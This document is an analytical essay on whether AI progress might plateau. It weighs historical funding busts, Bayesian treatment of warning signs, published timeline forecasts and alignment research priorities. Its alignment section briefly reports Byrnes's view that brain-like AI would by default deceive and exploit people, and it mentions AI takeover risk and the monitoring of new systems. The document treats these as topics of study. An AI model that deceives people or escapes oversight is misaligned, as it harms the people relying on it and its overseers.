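MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. In the 1980s, such programs attracted far more money than AI had ever received. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how governments funded the field out of fear of Japan's computer industry, while start-ups sold software and specialized computers. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion in a decade, and Britain's Alvey programme had a budget of about £350 million.

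The most famous commercial success was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into lists of parts. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. But DEC had to keep the rules up to date, and by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and the specialists they had to hire were even scarcer than the experts the programs were meant to replace.

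The bust in Lisp machines had a different cause, technical progress in general-purpose computers. Lisp machines were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, then the main AI programming language. By about 1987, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money, and a market often estimated at half a billion dollars a year disappeared.

People in the field anticipated a bust while funding was still plentiful. At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster, and described a possible future in which the military's self-driving vehicles failed and start-ups collapsed. DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh considers the slump that followed to be the only real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they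 had at the peak.

More money would probably not have rescued expert systems. The Cyc project set out in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge as rules, so that a program could eventually learn the rest by reading. Cyc survived the bust and has grown to 30 million rules, but it has never achieved that goal. Expert systems were an exhausted method, and investors left after customers had discovered the costs.

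AI research continued, often under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Speech recognition had gone well even within Strategic Computing. DARPA's vehicle money had also supported a Carnegie Mellon group whose car steered itself for 98% of a trip of about 2,850 miles across America in 1995. Neural networks, which textbooks of the early 1980s had dismissed, were reading handwritten cheques by the late 1990s. An observer who treated the collapse of expert-systems companies as a plateau in AI would have missed the methods that produced today's systems. AI funding in South Korea rose during the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

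### Clean energy, gene therapy and self-driving cars

Solar power is the clearest case of a bust without a technical slowdown. Venture capital for clean-energy companies fell from about $5 billion in 2008 to about $2 billion in 2013. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan calculated in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016) that venture investors put over $25 billion into the sector between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half. Yet the price of solar panels fell from about $4 a watt in 2008 to under 80 cents in 2013.

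Only part of that fall was technical progress. Solar panels have historically become about 20% cheaper each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. Capacity grew roughly ninefold in those five years, just over three doublings, which would account for a fall of about half. That is still rapid progress. Much of the rest of the fall came from the end of a silicon shortage and a glut of Chinese factories.

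Solar panels kept improving because most of the money for improving them came from outside venture capital. German subsidies had created a large market, and Chinese banks lent manufacturers the money for bigger factories. Panel prices then fell, which ruined some of the start-ups. Solyndra, which had designed panels that avoided expensive silicon, went bankrupt in 2011 after silicon became cheap.

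Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. Its bust began in September 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus carrying a gene. No consistent record of investment survives from those years, but the number of new trials approved worldwide fell by about a quarter between 1999 and 2003 and did not clearly pass its old level until about 2008. Biotechnology shares also crashed in 2000, so Gelsinger's death explains only part of the lost funding.

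The technical record during the bust was mixed. In 2000 a French team reported gene therapy's first clear success, restoring the immune systems of infants born without working ones. But five of the 20 children treated in that trial and a similar British one later developed leukaemia, because the inserted genes had switched on cancer-causing genes nearby. The setback was therefore partly technical, so researchers had to develop safer ways to deliver genes. The Pennsylvania laboratory discovered some of the most useful delivery viruses between 2002 and 2004. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. Companies developing gene and cell therapies raised about $20 billion in 2020.

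Expectations for self-driving cars fell before funding did. Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, at $175 billion in 2018, but outside investors reportedly valued it at about $30 billion in 2020. Venture funding for the sector peaked in 2021, then fell by more than half in 2022. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that October, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending over $10 billion.

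Waymo's technology kept improving while its valuation dropped. Its test cars in California drove about 11,000 miles between driver takeovers in 2018 and about 30,000 in 2020. The figure depends heavily on where the cars drive, and it fell to about 8,000 in 2021 after the company moved much of its testing to busier streets in San Francisco. Paid trips are a better measure, and they rose from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and over 400,000 in early 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. The bust had removed its weaker rivals, while a rich parent company funded Waymo through it.

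### When money leads and when it follows

The table compares the seven busts. Recovery means that funding, or the closest available measure of it, returned to its old peak. The dates for the AI cases are rough because no complete budget record exists.

| Case | Funding peak | Size of fall | Technical trend during the fall | Years from peak to recovery | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US magnetic fusion | 1977 | 70% by 1999 | Records rose until 1997, then stopped | 44, through private money | Cheap oil, tight budgets and the cost of the next machine |
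| US machine translation | Mid-1960s | Nearly all | Slow | About 25 | Poor results |
| AI in the 1970s | Early 1970s | Unknown, mostly at a few laboratories | Continued | About 10 | New military funding rules and the Lighthill report |
| AI in the late 1980s | About 1987 | Large, but no full record | Expert systems stalled, other methods improved | Over 20 | High upkeep, missed targets and cheaper computers |
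| Clean-energy venture capital | 2008 | About 60% by 2013 | Solar panels became about 80% cheaper | About 10 | Poor returns and the financial crisis |
| Gene therapy | 1999 | About a quarter, in new trials | First successes, then leukaemia cases | About 9, in new trials | A patient's death and the biotechnology crash |
| Self-driving cars | 2021 | More than half in 2022 | Driverless service expanded | About 5 | Missed deadlines and costlier capital |

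We cannot estimate the probability that a bust will lead to a plateau from these seven cases. Historians remember these fields partly because the money came back, so the sample leaves out technologies that investors abandoned for good. The cases are also hard to compare because they use different measures, such as the number of new medical trials and the amount of spending. Recovery times are of little use for forecasting because they range from about five years to 44.

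The cases contradict some simple rules about funding and technical progress. A bust need not slow a technology down, as solar panels show, and investors can put large sums into a method that is nearing its limits, as they did with expert systems. In gene therapy, one event both reduced funding and exposed a technical problem, so there is no clear answer to whether funding or technical progress faltered first.

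Falling funding was the best early warning of slowing progress in magnetic fusion, where further records required a huge machine that only governments would buy. It was a poor guide to progress in solar panels and self-driving cars, because other funders kept paying after venture investors left. These cases suggest asking, when funding for a technology falls, whether another source can pay for the next step and how long existing equipment can keep producing results.

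Frontier AI models, like fusion, need expensive equipment that few organisations can afford, although today's AI developers have customers as well as investors. But AI companies replace their chips every few years and train new models within months, so losing their funding would probably affect progress within a year or two, rather than a decade later, as in fusion.

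## Combining the signs into a probability

Anyone looking at a slowdown in AI will usually see several signs at once, such as a disappointing model, falling budgets and a run of gloomy articles. The strength of each sign as evidence of a plateau depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in plateaus divided by how often it appears in lulls (temporary slowdowns or false alarms). A sign that appears in 60% of plateaus and 20% of lulls has a ratio of 3. Even a dramatic sign doesn't help distinguish the two if it is equally common in both, which gives it a ratio of 1.

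No existing dataset gives these ratios. The AI Impacts survey of stalled technologies left out stalls shorter than five years, so it describes plateaus but can't show how often lulls had the same signs. A small sample would give only a rough estimate. If a sign appeared in three of four plateaus and one of four lulls, its ratio would be 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 18.

### Ranking the signs

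The ratios below are therefore rough judgments. The last column gives the evidence for each sign's place in the ranking.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Progress falls further than research inputs can explain | 4 | Judgment, informed by the economics of research |
| Several independent measures slow together | 3 | Partly data, from US productivity |
| No rival method works, even in the laboratory | 2.5 | Data, from a handful of stalls |
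| The technology is close to a well-understood limit | 2 | Data, from a handful of stalls |
| Every major source of funding shrinks | 2 | Data, from seven busts with mixed results |
| Researchers leave for other fields | 1.5 | Judgment, with almost no data |
| The press turns gloomy | About 1 | Data, from two false alarms in AI |

The top sign makes it unlikely that a shortage, a loss of funding or deliberate restraint caused the slowdown. The cause could still be an exhausted method that researchers are about to replace, so the ratio is no higher than 4. The sign also has to cover the whole field, not just one method such as pretraining.

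When several measures slow together, a fault in one of them is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Kahn and Rich needed figures on pay and consumption, as well as output, to see that US productivity growth had changed.

The presence of a rival method best distinguished short slowdowns from long ones in the historical cases. Optical fibre, which already had a better method in the laboratory, recovered much sooner than lasers, superconductors or clock speeds, which had none. This sign ranks only third because the right method is easier to recognise in hindsight. Known limits rank lower because the supposed limit on superconductors proved wrong.

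A drop in funding is a useful sign of a lasting plateau only when nobody is left to pay for the next step. Given the solar and self-driving busts, a fall in venture capital alone should get a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it should barely change the probability of a lasting plateau.

Whether a researcher's departure is evidence of a plateau depends on why they left. Moving to another field because nothing works any more is evidence of one. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a very different case, in which Jacob Coxon publicly quit a research job at Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity by about 2030.

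Press mood comes last because it has been misleading. In August 2025, when GPT-5 was disappointing reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than in 2024 (about every 185 days) or over the longer record (about every 210 days).

### Whether the hype cycle helps

If the popular theory of the hype cycle were right, a wave of disappointment would be a reason to expect a recovery. The research and advisory firm Gartner publishes charts of these cycles, which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. A technology starts with a trigger, rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment, climbs a slope of enlightenment and ends on a plateau of productivity, which means settled, widespread use, not a stall in capability. Gartner says its method shows "how a technology or application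 will evolve over time".

Published tests give the hype cycle theory little support. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) notes that researchers had been "scarcely successful" in verifying the cycle. Its own test, based on publications about the light-emitting materials in OLED screens, finds agreement "at least at a qualitative level". *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) considers the cycle useful for predicting how the public will receive a technology, but notes that the length and intensity of each stage vary significantly between technologies. According to *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), the literature has only sketched how the curve of expectations interacts with the curve of technical maturity. The encyclopedia article *Gartner hype cycle* concludes from the research that the theory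 is "inconsistently true at best".

The hype cycle's main problem for a forecaster is that its trough can last any number of years. It therefore fits all seven busts, even though funding took between about 5 and 44 years to recover from them. It even fits a technology that never recovers, because a believer can always say that the trough isn't over. The evidence for the cycle also concerns attention and sentiment, which can recover while capability stays flat. The hype cycle therefore gives no reason to assign press mood a ratio other than 1.

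### Bayes' rule with one sign and with two

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After AI progress has visibly slowed, an analyst might give a 10% chance, before looking at any signs, that the slowdown is a plateau. That is odds of 1 to 9. If the analyst then finds a sign that is three times as likely in a plateau as in a lull, the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

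Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such slowdowns, 100 are plateaus and 900 are lulls. If the sign appears in 60% of plateaus and 20% of lulls, it appears in 60 plateaus and 180 lulls. Only 60 of those 240 slowdowns are plateaus, because lulls are nine times as common to begin with.

A missing sign is also evidence. In this example, 40% of plateaus and 80% of lulls lack the sign, a ratio of 0.5, so its absence would lower the probability of a plateau from 10% to about 5%.

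Suppose the analyst now finds a second sign, also with a ratio of 3. If the two signs were independent, the odds would rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. But signs often share a cause. For example, a stall in programming ability would slow both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, since both rely heavily on programming tasks. If, among slowdowns that show the first sign, the second appears in 90% of plateaus and 60% of lulls, then the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

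| Evidence | Odds of a plateau | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No signs checked | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One sign | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two signs, wrongly treated as independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Two signs, allowing for the overlap | 4.5 to 9 | 33% |
| Second sign only repeats the first | 3 to 9 | 25% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the top five signs in the ranking would raise the probability of a lasting plateau from 10% to 93%, which is far too high because the signs overlap. The error grows with each sign added. When a technology is approaching a limit, it will also improve less than its inputs would predict, and rival methods will also fail, so those three signs partly repeat the same evidence.

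Forecasts of fast progress can also count the same evidence more than once. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave earlier forecasts for the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They gave four reasons: a new version of METR's time horizons, results for newly tested models, a faster estimated doubling time, and a lower bar for the milestone, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. The first three all come from METR's data, and Opus 4.6 was one of the newly tested models, so a reader who treated the four reasons as separate evidence would change their own forecast too much.

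### The scorecard for December 2026

AI has no visible slowdown to diagnose at present, so the signs can only warn of a future one.

| Sign | Reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Progress compared with inputs | Progress has sped up, but developers publish few figures on inputs | Cannot be read |
| Independent measures, checkable tasks | The capabilities index and time horizons are both rising quickly | Away from a plateau |
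| Independent measures, open-ended work | Some improvement, but weak results on judgment and slower growth in OpenAI's internal horizon | Mixed |
| Rival methods | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and AI research labour have all contributed recently | Away from a plateau |
| Closeness to a limit | Nobody has established a limit on general capability | Cannot be read |
| Funding | Revenue was growing faster than the cost of compute in early 2026, and spending has not fallen | Away from a plateau |
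| Departures | No public count, and the best-known recent resignation was over danger | Cannot be read |
| Press mood | Mostly fear of rapid progress, with some reports that scaling is running out | Mixed |

Outsiders cannot observe the most valuable sign. Chan and colleagues list researcher headcount, the division of computing power and capital's share of research spending among the neglected measures that companies could track fairly easily. Even access to internal evidence may not settle the question. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

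Employees of frontier AI companies seem more worried about progress being too fast than about it stalling. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories chose themselves, so the statement is weak evidence of what most staff expect, but it is hard to reconcile with a widespread private belief that progress is about to stop.

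We can start from the historical base rate, which is about a 4% chance in any given year that a technology still improving enters a stall of at least five years, or odds of 1 to 24. The healthy readings should lower this only a little, because most signs appear after a stall has begun. In 1975, for example, a scorecard for laser intensity would have looked excellent, a year before a 19-year stall. If the readings are three quarters as likely before a plateau as otherwise, which is another judgment, the odds fall to 1 to 32, or about a 3% chance that a plateau in AI begins during 2027. If the risk then returned to 4% a year, the chance of one beginning by the end of 2030 would be about 14%.

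Both figures are very rough. Reasonable people could put the chance anywhere from 1% to 8% for 2027, and from 5% to 30% by 2030. Research inputs cannot keep growing at their recent pace for long, which raises the risk later in the decade. AI's growing contribution to AI research lowers it. The estimates leave out a lasting agreement to slow AI down, because that depends on politics and not on these signs.

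### How published outlooks compare

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, call all four plausible and assign no probabilities. Their view is compatible with a 14% chance of a plateau, but equally compatible with 5% or 40%.

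The details of the stall scenario are already out of date. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and has AI levelling off at software tasks that take a person about four hours, twice the level at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. In the scenario where progress slows, models reach two-day software tasks by mid-2030. Even if a day means 24 hours, that is less than double the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November.

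A plateau could still begin at a higher level, for the reasons Hobbs and colleagues give, such as a fundamental limit or a collapse in investment. They compare a stall in AI to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Engineers knew the cause, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, but nobody has identified a comparable barrier for AI.

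Another published scenario, "Plateau" in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, has been less accurate. In it, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls, but neither has happened. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and has no group in which progress stops.

Agreement between the OECD's range and the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, should count for little more than either one alone, because the two are not independent. The OECD's scenarios contributed to the safety report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Hobbs and colleagues in turn thank the safety report's writing team, and Bengio, for their input.

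The AI Futures Project expects almost the opposite of a plateau. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, forecast that AI would probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that developers do not deliberately slow down much.

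The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A surprise of that size should change a forecast a lot, but it should also reduce trust in the model. One of their new estimates, a median of February 2027, comes from the same model, using only the runs that match METR's figure. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

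The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates the chance of the 2027 research milestone at somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in a noisy trend can move such dates a lot.

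In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each forecaster's estimate of when the Automated Coder would arrive, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, and Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050. Waits that long are hard to imagine without a plateau, so their August views were not far from the 14% estimate. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030, which suggests he thought a plateau was much less likely.

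Prominent sceptics don't predict a plateau either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. But they see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

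Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published before METR's assessment of Anthropic, calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Even so, Naam expected progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether the loop will become self-sustaining, but neither considers a plateau by 2030 the most likely outcome.

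### What would change the estimate by March 2027

A new time horizon will probably attract the most attention at the next quarterly review. The best public model should reach about 51 hours by early March if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, but only about 32 hours if progress dropped to a quarter of that pace in late November. METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish these paces cleanly. A result of exactly 32 hours would be about 2.5 times as likely under the slower pace as under the faster one if the confidence interval spans a factor of 4, and only about 1.4 times as likely if it spans a factor of 11. The reading would also be the same whether the slowdown was lasting or temporary.

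Other results could matter as much:

- **A third round of Epoch's tests on real work.** If no developer's best model improved, the mixed reading on open-ended work would turn into a warning.
- **New tests of open-ended research.** Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly. Papers that pass expert review would make a plateau in this kind of work less likely.
- **Figures on research inputs.** Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect data on computing power and capital spending in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Inputs growing much faster than before, with no gain in pace, would be the most worrying result.
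- **Spending and prices.** Developers buying fewer chips while rental prices fall would point to lost funding or deliberate restraint.

Some news should hardly change the estimate. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until January, so it would be unsurprising if it released no new flagship in the spring. Its share price is also a poor guide. Parekh reports that the shares dipped below their $83 offer price in late November and were trading at $98.85 within about a week.

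If a clear slowdown appears, the 3% figure no longer applies, because it describes a technology still advancing at full speed. The starting point becomes the share of slowdowns that turn into plateaus. Nobody has measured that share, so the 10% in the worked example is a guess. Starting from 10%, progress that fell further than inputs could explain would raise the probability of a plateau to about 31%. A slowdown in several independent measures would then raise it to 40%, with its usual ratio halved because the two signs overlap.

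## What alignment research should change under each diagnosis

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they don't. Much of it deals with particular models, so its value depends on how long those models, or others like them, remain in use. A way to make one model more honest, for example, may be worth little if the next model works differently.

The table compares four diagnoses, and its entries are judgments. The first column describes each kind of work while progress stays fast, and the other columns show what that work would gain or lose by comparison. An exhausted method counts as a lasting plateau if nobody replaces it within five years.

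| Kind of work | Fast progress continues | Shortage that will end | Exhausted method that a new one may replace | Lasting plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for present models | Urgent, but each fix soon dates | Gains, because the next models will be similar | Loses if the new method works differently | Gains, because the same models stay in use |
| Evaluations | Urgent, with a constant need for harder tests | Gains a little | Tests of behaviour keep their value | Moves towards how people use models |
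| Interpretability (study of a model's inner workings) | Useful if it pays off within a year or two | Gains | Loses in part | Gains most |
| Theory that fits any architecture | Too slow, unless AI can finish it | Gains a little | Gains most | Gains |
| Training new researchers | Short courses and quick hires | Gains if training ends before the shortage | Gains, for general skills | Gains |
| Institutions and law | Favours plans that are nearly ready | Gains | Gains, for rules not tied to one design | Gains time but loses political support |

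A shortage of chips or power is the simplest case. Developers who get more of either will probably train larger versions of designs they already have, so most safety results should carry over. The shortage gives researchers more time, but they should aim to finish their work before it ends, because progress can catch up quickly if hardware has piled up.

### If the next method works differently

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a change in AI methods would make alignment much harder. Today's language models learn mostly by imitating human text, and Byrnes thinks their generally decent behaviour also comes from that imitation. In a made-up example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining on human text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5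 tenfold increases in the model's chance of success.

Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to work more like a brain. It would get its goals from a reward signal that programmers write in code, and by default it would deceive and exploit people whenever that served its goals. Good behaviour in today's models would be little evidence of how such a system would behave. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of Byrnes's revised course, therefore makes the design of reward signals a research priority.

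Nobody has built the system Byrnes describes, so the forecast is speculative, but the worry that alignment research may not transfer applies to any large change of method. Some of that research would still be useful after such a change. A test that gives a system a tempting chance to cheat works on any system that can take it, and developers could use well-understood language models to monitor the new systems. But techniques for reading a model's written reasoning wouldn't help with a system that doesn't write its reasoning down.

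A replacement could arrive soon. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again:

chance of a replacement within x years = x ÷ (x + age of the present method)

The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and 36% within five. Taken literally, it implies a 64% chance that a stall beginning now would last long enough to count as a plateau. Alexander expects only a few months of confusion, because developers already have rival proposals and the computing power to try them. Stalls in other technologies varied too much in length to show which forecast is right.

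Working on several safety methods at once helps only if the methods fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds that many of them may share failures. In all but one of the methods it reviews, good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Two of the most robust in theory are Scientist AI, a design for AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people supervise a model with help from weaker ones. Both carry a high "safety tax", meaning extra cost or lost performance. A slowdown would be a good time to develop them, because a company that accepts this tax would fall behind its rivals less quickly.

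### Work that needs years

Interpretability research would gain the most from a lasting plateau because researchers could study the same kind of model for years. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, welcomed this research as a "longer timelines play" but doubted that it would be ready if powerful AI came soon. The essay compared relying on it in that case to trying to secure a nuclear reactor by doing particle physics two hours before start-up.

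Theory has the same problem, but it may keep some value even if time runs out. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that future AI researchers could take up an unfinished line of work, and that without such work to continue, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Handing work over to AI in this way depends on people being able to check what it produces. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful, which suggests that the handover would not yet go well.

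MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have delayed the approval of a COVID vaccine. If AI compressed decades of technological change into a few years, delays like that would matter far more. They also argue that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI becomes extremely capable. Fast progress therefore leaves too little time for slow reforms that haven't begun, but makes reforms that could finish in time more valuable.

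### Ord's argument about timing

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives a general account of which work should come first. People see distant threats poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. This is a reason to leave direct research on a particular risk (object-level work) until later. Ord thought it plausible that such research, done too early, would have less than a tenth of its later value.

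Four effects favour starting early:

- **Course-setting:** The sooner a field corrects its direction, the less effort it wastes.
- **Self-improvement:** A person or organisation that learns a skill early has longer to use it.
- **Growth:** Early recruits and donations can bring in more of both.
- **Serial depth:** If each step of a project depends on the one before, adding people can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect.

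Ord thought that early work on growing the field or setting its direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. In a survey from that period, the median expert estimate was that AI would have an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Ord therefore recommended building the field over the next decade and leaving most object-level research until afterwards, except for early research needed to find out whether a risk is real or to interest other academics.

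The same reasoning leads to different advice in 2026. If the benefit of an hour spent on recruitment compounds at 25% a year, it grows to two hours in about three years and a hundred in about 21, the return Ord thought possible. If progress stays fast, most of that growth will come too late, and the systems that matter are close enough to study directly. In a lasting plateau, field-building regains its advantage. If the plateau comes from an exhausted method, though, nearsightedness is a problem again, because researchers wouldn't know what kind of system they would face next.

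### The case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt argues for concentrating on short timelines, which are forecasts that AI will transform the world soon. He reasons that few people are working on the problem now, so each makes more difference, and that researchers can target their work precisely because they probably know which companies, methods and politicians will be involved.

A 2026 post by tlevin in the newsletter Multiplier quantifies this. It starts with a rough estimate, which Greenblatt endorsed, of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It then gives work triple weight if those decisions come before 2029, and a third of its normal weight if they come after 2036. The last column shows the result with less extreme weights of 1.5 and two thirds.

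| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after tlevin's weights | Share after gentler weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

The post applies the method to a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. Without the weights, studying scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 and working straight away scores 15 + 45 = 60. The weights triple the value of work before 2029, which raises the score for working straight away to 3 × 15 + 45 = 90 and leaves the score for studying at 63. The author concedes that the weights may be "totally wrong", but working straight away still scores higher as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

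### The case for long timelines

Some forecasters expect a much longer wait. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years away.

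Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about AI risk, because a book takes about five years to have an effect, but now considers that a mistake. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five, the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. If the chance is 70%, which is closer to some recent forecasts, the reduction is 70%. Ord also accepts that direct work is more neglected now than it will be later, but guesses that a project that takes five to ten years to produce results would still be someone's best option about half the time.

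Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Under its two estimates, that future is 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

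Forethought thinks experienced researchers can probably manage that, so they should focus on short timelines. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups that use AI, it favours timelines of more than ten years. These are rough guesses, and Forethought says it could easily have favoured different timelines if it had repeated the exercise on another day.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages and objected only to telling everyone to do it. Multiplier doubts that the field's present balance is far wrong. The camps differ mainly over how much more an hour of work achieves now than it would later, which nobody has measured.

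### When a plateau would justify relaxing

Relaxing here means dropping most of the work that pays off only if powerful AI arrives soon. It is a mistake if progress continues, while staying urgent is a mistake if progress has stopped. Let p be the probability of a lasting plateau, and let R be the cost of relaxing wrongly divided by the cost of staying urgent wrongly. Then

expected cost of relaxing = (1 − p) × R

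expected cost of staying urgent = p × 1

Relaxing has the lower expected harm only when p is greater than R ÷ (R + 1). If relaxing wrongly does nine times as much harm as wrongly not relaxing, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. The last column shows how strong the combined evidence must be to reach each threshold if the initial chance that a visible slowdown is a plateau is 10%.

| Cost ratio R | Relax only above | Likelihood ratio needed |
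|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 3 | 75% | 27 |
| 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 19 | 95% | 171 |

The two strongest signs of a plateau have a combined likelihood ratio of about 6, which raises the probability of a lasting plateau to 40%. That would not justify relaxing even if mistaking a slowdown for a plateau were no worse than the reverse. A disappointing year should therefore never be enough reason for the whole field to relax.

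The ratio of nine is an illustration, and smaller decisions have smaller ratios. A laboratory that moves staff from its least useful urgent project to long-term theory loses little if progress continues, and can move them back. Laboratories can therefore shift effort gradually as a plateau becomes more likely, starting long before the probability reaches 90%.

### What staying urgent costs

Gusev and Bernal Neira write that an institution that prepares for continued progress and meets a plateau "has lost nothing". They mean research institutions, which need new ways to check results and train students because of what today's models already do. The claim is reasonable for those changes, but not for everything people do in the name of urgency.

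Credibility is the most obvious loss. Leicht warns of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, in which politicians treat a plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false and then distrust new proposals from the same people. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht says that most experts on frontier AI earned their reputations by being right about fast progress, so a change of mood would also threaten the policies they support. *What happens if we have another AI winter* asks whether safety researchers with less influence could use the extra time well. Forecasters can limit the damage by giving ranges and saying that a plateau is possible.

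Overwork can also reduce a researcher's total output. Suppose an exhausting pace adds 20% to a researcher's output for three years but raises the chance of quitting afterwards by 10 percentage points. The gain is 0.6 years of work. If the researcher would otherwise have had ten more productive years, the expected loss is one year. The exhausting pace makes sense if the critical period ends within three years, but not in a plateau.

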